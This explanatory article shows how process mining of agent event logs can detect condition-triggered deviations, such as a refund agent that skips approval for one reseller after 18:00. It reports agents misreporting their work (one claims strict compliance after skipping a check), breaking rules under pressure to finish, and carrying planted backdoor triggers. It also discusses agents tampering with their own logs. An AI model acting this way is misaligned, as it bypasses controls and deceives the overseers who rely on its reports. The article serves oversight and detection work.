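# Finding condition-triggered deviations in AI agents by process mining of event logs

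## Agents, workflows and deviations that depend on a condition

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and calls tools, step by step, to carry out a task such as booking a meeting or refunding a customer. The organisation that runs the agent usually has a workflow in mind, which specifies the steps, their permitted order and their conditions. An agent can follow its workflow almost every time and still deviate from it whenever some condition holds, such as when an order comes from a particular customer, arrives after a certain hour, or follows a tool error. Process mining is a family of methods for studying how work is actually done from the records that computer systems keep. Researchers began developing it for business processes in the late 1990s. Agents also leave step-by-step records, so the same methods can in principle show where an agent deviates from its workflow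 and under what condition.

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The post names four parts of an agent: the model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. Behaviour depends on all four, so a deviation from the workflow can start outside the model, for example with a reworded instruction or a failing tool.

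A hypothetical refund agent must read each request, look up the order, check the refund policy, get staff approval, pay the refund and notify the customer, in that order. Often the software does not enforce the approval step. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes test environments for customer-service agents in which the policy exists only as text that the model is supposed to follow, while the tools carry out any well-formed call. In such an environment, a refund without approval goes through with no error message.

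The agent's own account of its work is not much help either. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. One handbook forbade sending an insurer a request based on laboratory results more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the results, which were a day too old, and then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. One has to look at the record of the agent's actions to learn whether a check took place.

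### Events, cases, traces and logs

An event is one recorded step. Most process mining tools need at least three facts about it, as van der Aalst and Carmona explain in *Process Mining Handbook* (2022): the case it belongs to, the activity, and the time. A case is one run of the process, here one refund request. Any further recorded fact, such as the amount or the reseller that sold the goods, is an attribute. The events of one case, in order, form its trace (writers on AI agents often say "trajectory"), and the traces that an analyst collects for study form the event log. Two cases from the refund agent might look like this:

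| Case | Activity | Time | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4711 | read request | 18:42:05 | R |
| 4711 | look up order | 18:42:09 | R |
| 4711 | check policy | 18:42:15 | R |
| 4711 | pay refund | 18:42:21 | R |
| 4711 | notify customer | 18:42:26 | R |
| 4712 | read request | 18:43:10 | K |
| 4712 | look up order | 18:43:13 | K |
| 4712 | check policy | 18:43:20 | K |
| 4712 | get approval | 18:51:02 | K |
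| 4712 | pay refund | 18:51:08 | K |
| 4712 | notify customer | 18:51:12 | K |

Agent software rarely writes rows as tidy as these, and turning its raw records into a log takes decisions of its own.

Case 4711 has no approval event. The log has rows only for steps that happened, so finding the omission requires comparing the trace with a description of what should have happened.

### A Petri net and its tokens

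Such a description is a process model, a formal statement of which traces the workflow permits or, if an analyst builds it from a log, which traces occur. One common kind is the Petri net, in which places represent the state of a case and transitions represent activities. Below, round brackets mark places and square brackets mark transitions. The second line continues from place p3 at the end of the first.

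```
(p0) → [read request] → (p1) → [look up order] → (p2) → [check policy] → (p3)
(p3) → [get approval] → (p4) → [pay refund] → (p5) → [notify customer] → (p6)
```

A case begins with one marker, called a token, in p0. A transition may fire only if every place that points to it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place the transition points to. So "read request" moves the token from p0 to p1, "look up order" moves it to p2, and so on until it reaches p6 and the case is complete.

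In a replay of case 4711, the first three events bring the token to p3. The next event, "pay refund", needs a token in p4, which is empty, so the net does not permit this trace. The token is stuck in p3, where the approval should have come next.

Petri nets are more useful for processes with parallel steps than for simple sequences. In van der Aalst and Carmona's pizza example, the transition "create base" puts one token in each of three places, for tomato, cheese and salami, and "bake in oven" can fire only when all three toppings are on. The net therefore permits all six orders of the toppings without needing a separate path for each.

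Choices work differently. Two transitions share an input place, and whichever fires takes the only token. A net that describes what the refund agent really does, and not what it should do, would need such a choice at p3:

```
(p3) → [get approval] → (p4)
(p3) → [skip]         → (p4)
```

Here "skip" is a silent transition, which moves the token but corresponds to no event in the log. The place p3 has become a decision point, and an analyst can attach a condition, called a guard, to each branch. For example, a guard could allow "skip" to fire only if the amount is below 20 euros.

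### What the three methods take in and give out

Conformance checking takes an event log and a process model. It reports where each trace departs from the model, usually with a fitness score between 0 and 1 for how well a trace or the whole log agrees with the model (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, 2025). With the six-step net as the model, it should report a missing approval in case 4711.

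Process discovery takes only an event log and returns a process model. If the log contains enough cases like 4711, the model may show the bypass around the approval step even if no one has suggested that one exists.

Decision mining takes a log with attributes and a model with at least one decision point, and returns guards for the branches. Van der Aalst's *Process Discovery from Event Data* gives a business example of such a rule, in which restocking orders worth under 15,500 euro usually go through without pre-approval. This rule is very close in form to the kind we would hope to find behind an agent's deviations, though it has one condition instead of two.

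All three methods were developed on records of work done by people and conventional software, and their use on agents is recent. For example, *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) applied discovery and conformance checking to 371 cases from a simulated coffee shop run by four agents, one of which decides on refunds.

### When a deviation counts as condition-triggered

A deviation is any difference between a trace and what the workflow permits. If the refund policy waived approval for small amounts, a small refund without approval would not be a deviation.

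Let D stand for "the case contains the deviation" and C for "the condition holds". The deviation is condition-triggered if

P(D | C) is much larger than P(D | not C),

where P(D | C) is the probability of the deviation among cases in which the condition holds, and P(D | not C) the probability among all other cases. The condition C is then the trigger. It can have several parts. Suppose that the refund agent skips approval in 90% of cases when the order came through reseller R and the request arrived after 18:00, and in 1% of cases otherwise. The two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.01, a ratio of 90. There is no agreed ratio at which "much larger" begins, and at 90 to 1 nobody needs one.

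A high rate of deviation does not show that the deviation depends on a condition. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a small team of agents 290 times on the same sum. The manager agent had instructions to delegate all calculation, yet in most runs it called the arithmetic tools itself. Every run had the same input, so there are no runs with a different input to compare and no evidence that something in the input triggered the deviation.

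The definition also compares only frequencies, so a condition that meets it may not cause the deviation. For example, an agent may deviate more often after 18:00 because the staff who approve refunds have gone home and nobody answers its approval requests. Finding the link to the hour is useful, but the analyst would still need to find the unanswered requests to explain the deviation.

### Three sources of deviation

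A language model normally picks its output at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different steps. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tasks, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences of tools, the average similarity between runs of a task was 0.87. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences, depending on the model. Attributes of the task cannot explain these differences, because the task was the same in every run.

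Even so, the amount of random variation can depend on the case. Similarity was 0.79 on tasks that Yagubyan had deliberately left vague and 0.89 on the others. If vague requests come mainly from one reseller, that reseller will show more deviations than the rest, and it becomes harder to tell random variation from a triggered deviation.

*A situational trigger that nobody planted.* Some circumstances make an agent more likely to break a rule although no one trained it to respond to them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, and ran 12 openly available models through them. They varied where the rule appeared and whether the agent was under a push to finish, meaning instructions to continue until the task was done and reminders whenever it stopped. The share of runs with a violation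 came out as follows:

| Where the rule appeared | No push to finish | Push to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's own request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

With the push in place, moving the rule from the request to a document multiplied violations by about five. For rules in documents, the push added roughly a third. One of the runs resembles the refund example. A research grant payment needed two signatures but had only one. The agent, running on Gemma 4 12B, stopped twice, but after the second reminder it paid through an exception path meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the rule, the same model held the payment back through six reminders. The scenarios offer no permitted way to finish, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents break rules in ordinary work, and the differences between the conditions are more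 informative.

In a *backdoor*, someone has planted the link between trigger and behaviour, typically by adding examples to the training data. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes the result as a model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs and shows a chosen behaviour whenever the trigger is present. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, which *BackdoorAgent* (2026) defines as the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker specified. This is the same quantity as P(D | C). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an early study in which this rate exceeded 85% and the hidden behaviour never appeared without the trigger. A trigger can be an odd string of characters, but it can also be an ordinary fact, like a reseller or an hour. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026)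 include the user's city and the language of the request.

A backdoor and a trigger that nobody planted can leave exactly the same log. If the refund agent skips approval in 90% of cases when the condition holds and 1% when it doesn't, an analyst can't tell from those rates whether someone planted the behavior or it arose from the agent's instructions and environment. That requires other evidence, such as the training data or experiments on the model. But with enough cases and the right attributes in the log, the analyst can distinguish either one from random variation.

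### The refund log

Suppose that the refund agent has handled 10,000 cases. Reseller R accounts for 1,000 of them and 1,000 requests arrived after 18:00, with 100 cases in both groups. The agent skips approval at the rates given above, which produces these counts:

| Group | Cases | Rate of skipping | Skipped approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller R, after 18:00 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Reseller R, earlier | 900 | 1% | 9 |
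| Other sellers, after 18:00 | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Other sellers, earlier | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 1.89% | 189 |

These are expected values. In a real log of this size the number of chance skips would typically fall within about ten of 99.

The overall skip rate of 1.89% looks like mild carelessness. A reviewer who reads 50 cases at random has about a 64% chance of seeing none of the 90 triggered skips. Sorting the cases by one attribute helps, but it also misleads. Reseller R has a skip rate of 9.9%, against 1% for all other sellers, but the agent handles nine in ten of R's cases normally, so it would be wrong to conclude that it treats R's customers differently in general. Late requests also have a skip rate of 9.9%, and most of them get the normal treatment too.

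Of the 189 skipped approvals, 99 happened by chance, and nothing in a single trace distinguishes a chance skip from a triggered one. Meeting both conditions doesn't always lead to a skip either, since the agent still got approval in ten of the 100 cases that meet them.

The order of the steps is not enough to discover that the agent skips approval for reseller R after 18:00. If an analyst keeps only the activity names, and the agent makes no other mistakes, the 10,000 cases reduce to two sequences, one with approval (9,811 cases) and one without (189). Neither sequence includes the reseller or the hour, so the analyst can't recover the rule from them. If the analyst keeps every attribute, there are many possible conditions to check. Twenty attributes with ten values each give 200 single conditions and 19,000 pairs, and the analyst doesn't know in advance that the rule has two parts. A method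 has to use both the 189 cases without approval and the 9,811 with it to find the right combination.

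## Turning agent traces into an event log, and what the methods assume

Agent software produces telemetry, a running record of model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents, rather than tidy rows like those for cases 4711 and 4712. An analyst has to decide which records count as steps, which case each step belongs to, what to call it and which facts to attach to it. A mistake at this stage can later look exactly like a deviation, or hide one. According to van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, many process mining practitioners spend 60 to 80% of their effort preparing data.

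### What agent software records

Many tools for recording agents build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting telemetry from software. It records an operation as a span, which has a name, a start time, an end time and attributes. A span can have a parent. For example, when an agent calls a tool, the tool call's span is a child of the agent's span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for the operations, such as `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `chat` for a call to a model and `execute_tool` for a tool call.

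Suppose that a front-desk agent reads incoming messages and hands refund requests to the refund agent. Case 4711 might then leave twelve spans:

| Span | Parent | Name | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent front_desk | 18:42:01 | 18:42:27 |
| 2 | 1 | chat model-a | 18:42:01 | 18:42:03 |
| 3 | 1 | invoke_agent refund_agent | 18:42:03 | 18:42:27 |
| 4 | 3 | execute_tool get_request | 18:42:04 | 18:42:05 |
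| 5 | 3 | chat model-a | 18:42:05 | 18:42:08 |
| 6 | 3 | execute_tool get_order | 18:42:08 | 18:42:09 |
| 7 | 3 | chat model-a | 18:42:09 | 18:42:14 |
| 8 | 3 | execute_tool search_documents | 18:42:14 | 18:42:15 |
| 9 | 3 | chat model-a | 18:42:15 | 18:42:20 |
| 10 | 3 | execute_tool send_payment | 18:42:20 | 18:42:21 |
| 11 | 3 | chat model-a | 18:42:21 | 18:42:25 |
| 12 | 3 | execute_tool send_email | 18:42:25 | 18:42:26 |

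These spans are recorded only if someone sets up the recording. With the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), users mark the points they want to record, such as the start of a task, an agent's step or a message between agents. In the paper's example, a planner agent drafts a plan with one model call and sends it to a coder agent, which writes the answer with another. That gives two phases, two agent steps, one handoff and two model calls. If the user had not marked the handoff, the record would show both agents' steps but not that the planner had sent anything to the coder.

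In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compared in detail 16 approaches to logging. Most of these approaches record what each agent does locally, including inputs, results and timing. They record interactions between agents, such as handoffs, less consistently, and fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. A record of the refund agent's permissions could show whether it was allowed to pay without approval in that particular case.

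### From spans to rows

The analyst first has to choose what a case is. It could be one refund request, one conversation, one order or all of a customer's requests. An analyst who wants to know whether each refund had an approval should use the refund request as the case. In a hospital example from van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, grouping events by patient can lead to a very different analysis from grouping them by admission.

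OpenTelemetry has a field for a conversation ID, but requires it only when the software has one available, and it has no field for a refund request. Sometimes the ID exists but is hard to extract. In *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a change request for the website software Drupal, a developer explains that the spans contained everything needed to reconstruct a conversation, but only as prefixes in a free-form list of tags. Systems with several agents can also spread a case over several files. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs. Passing a shared trace identifier with each handoff would make this easier. In case 4711, the request number appears in span 4, and the parent links connect that span to the other eleven.

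The analyst next decides which spans to keep as activities and what to name them. Of the twelve spans, only the five tool calls correspond to steps of the workflow. In the five model calls the agent decides what to do next, and the two agent spans contain the other spans. If the analyst kept the model calls as activities, a "chat" would appear between every pair of steps. If the analyst named every tool call `execute_tool`, cases with and without approval would differ only in length. Tool names are usually a better choice, but the refund agent might use `send_email` both to ask staff for approval and to notify the customer. The analyst would then need the recipient's address to distinguish the two activities.

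Some activities can be named automatically. The pipeline in *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) treats all model calls with the same system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) as one activity, so nobody has to configure names for each agent. This works when each prompt corresponds to one job. The refund agent has one prompt for the whole workflow, so the method would merge its model calls into a single activity.

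A span has a start time and an end time, and the order of events can depend on which one the log uses. The log of case 4711 uses the end time. Suppose that in case 4712 the agent asked for approval at 18:43:25 and received it at 18:51:02, but had already paid at 18:45. By start time, the approval comes before the payment and the case looks fine, but by end time the payment comes first, which is a deviation. It's safest to keep both times. The analyst also needs to know what each record represents. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a logging framework that emits two events for a typical successful call, and counting each as a step would double every activity.

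Finally, the analyst attaches attributes. OpenTelemetry has fields for the agent's version, the model requested, the model that responded, and errors, but none for the reseller. The reseller appears in the result of the order lookup, and therefore in the messages between the agent's software and the model. The conventions make recording these messages optional and include a warning that they are likely to contain personal data. An organisation that keeps the default settings may therefore log every tool call without recording the reseller.

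With the messages available, case 4711 becomes:

| Case | Activity | Time | Span | Agent version | Request received | Reseller | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4711 | read request | 18:42:05 | 4 | 3.1 | 18:41 | | |
| 4711 | look up order | 18:42:09 | 6 | 3.1 | 18:41 | R | €140 |
| 4711 | check policy | 18:42:15 | 8 | 3.1 | 18:41 | R | €140 |
| 4711 | pay refund | 18:42:21 | 10 | 3.1 | 18:41 | R | €140 |
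| 4711 | notify customer | 18:42:26 | 12 | 3.1 | 18:41 | R | €140 |

The first row has no reseller because that value was not yet available to the agent. Copying the value to every row is convenient and usually harmless, but the log then no longer shows when it became available. The log includes a column for the time of receipt because the hidden rule depends on when the request arrived. A request that arrived at 17:58 and waited in a queue could have all its events after 18:00 without meeting the condition.

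### XES, object-centric logs and OpenTelemetry

The standard format for event logs is XES (eXtensible Event Stream), which IEEE adopted in 2016. The log, its traces and their events can each have any number of attributes, and shared definitions called extensions fix the meaning of common ones, such as the time. Classifiers specify which attributes make up an activity's name, so an analyst can switch from tool names to agent names without rebuilding the log. Another extension distinguishes the start of an activity from its completion, but few logs record which start belongs to which completion. If the refund agent starts two payments and then completes two, there are two ways to pair them.

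XES loses any relation that does not fit into a single case. If an employee approves three refunds with one click, for example, the analyst has to copy that approval into three traces. An object-centric log lets an event refer to any number of objects of different types, so the approval stays one event linked to three refunds and one employee. According to *An object-centric core metamodel for IoT-enhanced event logs* (2025), the object-centric format OCEL is the main contender to replace XES. The second version of OCEL can also record changes in an object's attributes over time, such as a customer's risk rating rising halfway through a case.

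Methods that expect one case per event can't read such a log directly, so the analyst has to flatten it by choosing one type of object as the case. Van der Aalst describes three problems with this in van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, and each has a counterpart in the refund process:

- *Convergence.* If the case is the refund, the single approval appears three times, and a count of approvals comes out too high.
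- *Deficiency.* Events without a link to any refund disappear, such as an edit to the policy document.
- *Divergence.* If the case is the customer, steps from different refunds mix in one trace, and an approval for one refund can appear to cover another.

OpenTelemetry records details that neither kind of log has a standard place for, such as how spans are nested and how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) are in each call. But it was designed to monitor software, and its traces need not be sequential. *Interoperability From OpenTelemetry to Kieker* (2025), on converting traces for another monitoring tool, notes that OpenTelemetry represents asynchronous calls, in which one operation can continue while others start. Turning such a trace into a single sequence adds an order that may not have existed.

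### SAP's coffee-shop study

Vu and colleagues at the software company SAP have done the whole conversion for agents. Their format conforms to XES, so existing process mining tools can read it. Its six event types are a user's prompt, the start of an agent's work, its finish, a model call, a tool call, and a transfer to another agent. Attributes record the model's name, token counts, cost, duration, tool call arguments, errors and, where the model provides it, the text of its reasoning. In one log fragment they published, a customer asks for an espresso for Max, the order agent starts 3 milliseconds later, a model call takes 691 milliseconds, and the agent then calls the tool `process_order`.

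The 371 cases came from a one-hour exercise in which 18 practitioners interacted with four agents, which handled orders, inventory, coffee-making and customer service. All four agents ran on GPT-4.1, and the researchers induced failures such as hallucinations and loops. On average, a case involved 2.3 agents and took 1 minute 49 seconds from prompt to result. The model calls for all 371 cases cost a total of $9.82.

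Comparison with the specification showed that the order agent skipped `calculate_total` and the coffee-making agent skipped `estimate_prep_time`. The coffee-making agent then remade an item, which the specification did not permit at that point. In a group of similar orders, 13 included the time estimate and 4 did not. All 17 were completed, so the outcome alone would not have revealed the difference.

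The four orders without an estimate resemble the refund cases without approval. But the study doesn't report what, if anything, set them apart from the other 13, and with so few orders, chance could explain the difference. It also doesn't report what share of the induced failures the analysis found. The study shows that an analyst can see a skipped step in an agent's log, but it didn't test whether the log can also reveal the condition behind the skip.

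Afterwards, the 18 practitioners explored dashboards of the results and filled in a survey. The comparison of process variants was picked as one of the most valuable views by 78% of them, agent performance by 50% and compliance by 44%. At least a moderate gain in transparency was reported by 83%, and 72% called the insights helpful or very helpful. The main barriers to adoption were governance and compliance (25%), integration with other tools (25%) and lack of skills (20%). The practitioners gave these opinions after a guided session, and they were not tested on whether they could correctly identify a deviation.

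Vu and colleagues name several other limits. The failures were staged, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often agents fail in production. The format treats a whole conversation as one case and can't split it if the customer moves on to something new. Some models supply no reasoning text, so an analyst can see that an agent deviated but can't see its stated reason. When there is reasoning text, analysts still need to check it against the actions, because an agent can report following a procedure it has just broken.

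### Is every event in the right case?

Conformance checking, process discovery and decision mining all take the log as given, starting with how its events are grouped into cases. If the analyst treats each conversation as a case, staff may approve a refund in one case and the agent may pay it in another. The second case then looks like a payment without approval. If this happened to 2% of the 9,811 approved refunds, it would add about 196 false deviations to the 189 real ones.

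The opposite error, putting two refunds in one case, hides deviations. If a customer asks for two refunds in one conversation and staff approve only one, a check for "an approval somewhere before the payment" passes both. Grouping errors are most harmful when they depend on an attribute. If customers of reseller K tend to come back in a second conversation, the false deviations will be concentrated among K's customers and suggest a trigger that doesn't exist.

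### Does a name always mean the same step?

Names in agent telemetry change often. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry advises that existing recording software keep emitting the old version by default, so one organisation's logs can contain both old and new names. As of August 2026, the conventions still had the status "Development", according to the vendor TrueFoundry. A model upgrade can also change the name of a model call, because the default name under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes the requested model.

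An analyst can translate old names into new ones only if their meaning has stayed the same. Wang and colleagues found that putting records from different sources into a common format does not make them equivalent, because each translation depends on rules written for its source. Two records may both have the type "tool call" even though one represents a request and the other a completed action.

The agents may also change. Darbari, Salavati and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Self-Rewriting System*, consider systems that add, modify and retire their own tools, roles and skills while in use. They argue that existing research on changing processes assumes a roughly fixed set of activities, and that no public task yet exists for mining agent traces without this assumption. They propose a benchmark with new tools, changed roles and planted patterns, but report no results on it.

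Suppose the agent in the refund log gets a new tool, `issue_refund`, on 1 June and stops using `send_payment`. A conformance check against the old model would report a missing payment in every later case. Decision mining would find a very accurate rule that separates cases before 1 June from those after it, but this rule would only reflect the software update.

### Is the order reliable?

Business logs often have coarse timestamps. Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook mentions a widely used log from a Dutch hospital in which 85% of events have the same timestamp as the event before, mostly because the hospital recorded only dates. In a log of sepsis patients, 30% do. Agent telemetry is usually much finer, and the coffee-shop log records times to the millisecond.

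Precise timestamps from different machines can still put events in the wrong order. In case 4712 the approval came at 18:51:02 and the payment at 18:51:08. If the approval system's clock ran ten seconds fast, the log would show the approval at 18:51:12, after the payment, and a conforming case would look like a deviation. One remedy is to record a partial order, which leaves two events unordered when it's unclear which came first. Not every tool accepts a partial order, and a tool that needs a sequence will put the events in some order anyway.

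### Did the software record every step?

A conformance checker cannot distinguish an unrecorded step from a skipped one. If a manager approves refunds by phone, the log contains no approvals, and the analyst will notice. Small losses are more troublesome. If the system loses 1% of approval events at random, about 98 of the 9,811 approved refunds will appear to have skipped approval, and the number of apparent skips outside the trigger will roughly double.

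Events may also be lost in a non-random way. The framework in *AgentTrace* keeps the agent running when logging fails, and writes records to a local file if it can't send them to the central store. An analyst who reads only the central store will miss those events. If the connection fails mainly in the busy evening hours, approvals will be missing from the central store after 18:00, and the log will show a link between missing approvals and the hour that has nothing to do with the agent's choices. Some organisations also keep only a sample of traces to save money, which may remove rare deviations entirely.

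Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence the software didn't record during the run. Some tools guess at an agent's missing reasoning from its inputs and outputs. An analyst should store these guesses separately from the recorded events.

### Does the agent behave the same way throughout the log?

Most methods pool all the cases and look for one rule. If the agent changed during the period, the pooled rate is an average of different behaviours. Suppose the refund log covers a year, and the hidden rule was present only in a new agent version used for the last three months. Of the 100 cases that meet both conditions, about 25 would come from those months and have a skip rate of 90%, while the other 75 would have a rate of 1%. The overall rate would be 23%. Splitting the log by agent version recovers the 90% rate, if the log includes the version.

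Recording only the model's version may not be enough. Darbari and colleagues describe a network-operations agent that applies a newly retrieved instruction and thereby changes the measurements engineers later use to retrain another part of the system. When quality falls, the cause could be the documents, the tools, the model or the safety policy. A small example from the paper shows why checking these separately can fail. Two warning signals are each on half the time. Under cause A they are always both on or both off, and under cause B exactly one is on. Each signal alone looks the same under both causes, so only the combination distinguishes them. This is a reason to store the versions of the model, the instructions and the policy document together on every case in the refund log, rather than in three separate change records.

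### Are the cases independent?

Statistical tests usually assume that cases are independent. But an agent with a memory might skip one approval by chance, store the note "no approval needed for reseller R", and follow it 89 more times. All 90 skips in the log would then result from one accident. The association with reseller R would be real, but the 90 cases would be much weaker evidence of a built-in rule than 90 independent decisions.

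Shared circumstances have a similar effect. A single outage of the approval system could produce forty skips in twenty minutes, all after 18:00. In the coffee-shop study, the 371 cases came from a workshop with 18 people, about 21 cases per person, so one participant's way of ordering could shape a cluster of traces. Before trusting any count of cases, an analyst can sort the deviations by time, session and customer to look for such clusters.

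### Could the agent have altered the log?

Log tampering has seldom been a concern in business process mining, since a purchasing clerk rarely has write access to the event database. An agent may well have access to its own log files, particularly if it can run code. Wang and colleagues found that most logging approaches run inside the agent's own software. This provides rich context, but anything that can change the software can also change the record.

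A few approaches record the agent from outside. One tool in the survey, AgentSight, uses probes in the operating system and at the point where traffic to the model is encrypted, so it works without the agent's cooperation. Others record calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Records made from outside contain less information about what the agent was doing, and matching them to cases takes extra work. Only a few systems combine records from inside and outside the agent.

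An agent can make a log misleading without tampering with files. If the refund log records "get approval" whenever the agent reports having obtained it, the event shows only that the agent claimed to have approval. It would be better to take approvals from the system that staff use and payments from the bank's records, and compare both with what the agent logged.

### Does the log contain the trigger before the deviation?

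This assumption matters most for finding a hidden rule. No method can find a rule about the reseller if the log doesn't record the reseller. A decision tree, for example, will still split cases using whatever attributes it has. The methods need either the trigger itself or a stand-in that varies with it, such as the bank account that receives reseller R's refunds. A stand-in may be good enough to flag cases, but it gives the analyst the wrong description of the rule, and it stops working if R changes banks.

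Default settings make some triggers much easier to lose than others. Analysts can work out the hour from the timestamps in any log. They can find a keyword in the customer's message only if the organisation chose to record messages, and even then OpenTelemetry lets recording software shorten or filter them. Recording the agent's standing instructions is also optional, so a reworded instruction may leave no sign except a change in behaviour. Privacy measures can remove a trigger too. SAP, where Vu and colleagues work, plans a product that strips or disguises personal data in agent traces before analysis. Analysts could still find the refund rule if each reseller's name, including R, were replaced with a consistent code, but not if the column were deleted.

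For each attribute, the analyst has to ask whether its value existed when the agent finished checking the policy and had to choose between asking for approval and paying. The reseller, the amount and the time of receipt were known by then, but the duration of the case, the final status of the refund and any later complaint from the customer were not. Case 4711 took 21 seconds, while case 4712 took about eight minutes, most of it waiting for approval. If the analyst includes duration as an attribute, a learning method may well find that refunds completed within a minute lack approval. That rule would be almost perfectly accurate but useless as an explanation, because the short duration is a result of skipping approval.

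## Locating departures by conformance checking

Once the log is ready, an analyst can use conformance checking to find which of the 10,000 refund cases deviate from the workflow, and at which step. Conformance checking uses the whole trace because the outcome of a case doesn't show whether it deviated. Cases 4711 and 4712, for example, both ended with a paid refund and a notified customer. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates tests of whether agents comply with written policies, similarly criticizes existing benchmarks because a check of the final state can't show whether the agent followed the procedure, and because the verdicts of a language model acting as judge vary. The three main techniques of conformance checking are token replay, alignments and rule checking.

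### Token replay

Token replay takes a trace and a Petri net, and fires the net's transitions in the order of the events. If a transition lacks a token, the replay inserts one and carries on. It counts the tokens it had to insert (missing), the tokens left over at the end (remaining), and all the tokens that the case consumed and produced. The token that starts the case counts as produced, and the one that leaves the final place counts as consumed. The score is

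fitness = ½ (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining / produced)

In case 4711, five transitions fire, and each consumes one token and produces one. The start token adds one to the total produced and the end token adds one to the total consumed, so both totals are 6. One token is missing from p4 when the agent pays, and one remains in p3, where the approval should have consumed it. The fitness is therefore 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. From the positions of the missing and remaining tokens, the analyst can also see that the payment happened without the step that fills p4.

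Inserted tokens can make later deviations in the same trace harder to detect. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) points out that a place can end up with several tokens even in a net that normally never puts more than one there. For example, the refund agent might pay without approval, then get approval, pay again and notify the customer. The replay inserts a token for the first payment. The token left in p3 then lets "get approval" fire, so the second payment replays without a missing token. The only sign of the double payment is a surplus token in p5.

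The score also depends on how the net is drawn. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding one silent transition can change it. If the refund net began with a silent transition, it would permit the same traces, but both totals for case 4711 would rise to 7 and its fitness to 0.86. Token replay is still attractive for large logs because it is fast, and *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) describes an even faster version.

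### Alignments

An alignment matches the trace with a complete run of the model, one move at a time. In a synchronous move, the trace and the model take the same step. In a log move, the trace contains an event that the model does not permit at that point, so only the trace advances. In a model move, the model requires a step that the trace lacks, so only the model advances. The best alignment for case 4711 has five synchronous moves and one model move, with ≫ marking the side that stands still:

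| Trace | read request | look up order | check policy | ≫ | pay refund | notify customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | read request | look up order | check policy | get approval | pay refund | notify customer |

A cost function assigns a cost to each move, usually 0 for a synchronous move or a silent transition and 1 for a log move or a visible model move. Case 4711 then has a cost of 1. Fitness is 1 minus the case's cost divided by the worst-case cost, where every event in the trace is a log move and every step in the model's shortest run is a model move. Here the worst-case cost is 5 + 6 = 11, so the fitness is 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91. This differs from the 0.83 under token replay only because the formulas differ.

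Finding the alignment with the lowest total penalty is a shortest-path problem. Each point in the search space combines a position in the trace with a state of the net. Case 4711 has six positions (before the first event and after each of the five) and seven places where the token can be, which makes 42 points. After three synchronous moves, the next event is "pay refund" and the token is in p3. Treating the payment as a log move adds 1 to the penalty, and the approval and payment that the model still requires will add 2 more. Making a model move on "get approval" also adds 1, but the rest of the trace then matches with no further penalty. According to van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook, the best-known technique uses the A* algorithm, which ranks points by the penalty so far plus an estimate of the remaining penalty and explores the lowest first. The estimate is never too high, so the first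 complete path the algorithm settles on has the lowest possible total penalty.

### What the log's average hides

To calculate fitness for the whole log, the analyst divides the total penalty across all cases by the largest possible total and subtracts the result from 1. The 189 cases without approval have a penalty of 1 each and the other 9,811 have none. The largest possible total is 119,811, so the log's fitness is 1 − 189/119,811, or about 0.998. If the agent had no trigger and skipped approval in 1% of all cases, fitness would be about 0.999. The trigger, which makes the agent skip approval 90% of the time for one group of customers, therefore lowers fitness by less than 0.001.

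The score doesn't depend on which step went wrong, either. If the agent had always obtained approval but looked up the order twice in 189 cases, the fitness would again be about 0.998. One can penalize a missing approval more heavily, but the score would still average over all customers and hours.

To find a trigger, the analyst first uses the alignments to label each case. Explaining the "yes" labels is a separate step. The label goes in a new column in the table of cases, beside the reseller, the time of receipt and the amount, and records whether the alignment contains a model move on "get approval". It is "yes" for case 4711 and "no" for case 4712. Labeling takes little compute, because an alignment of steps alone depends only on the sequence. The refund log has only two distinct sequences, so two alignments are enough to label all 10,000 cases.

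### Why the same deviation can get different labels

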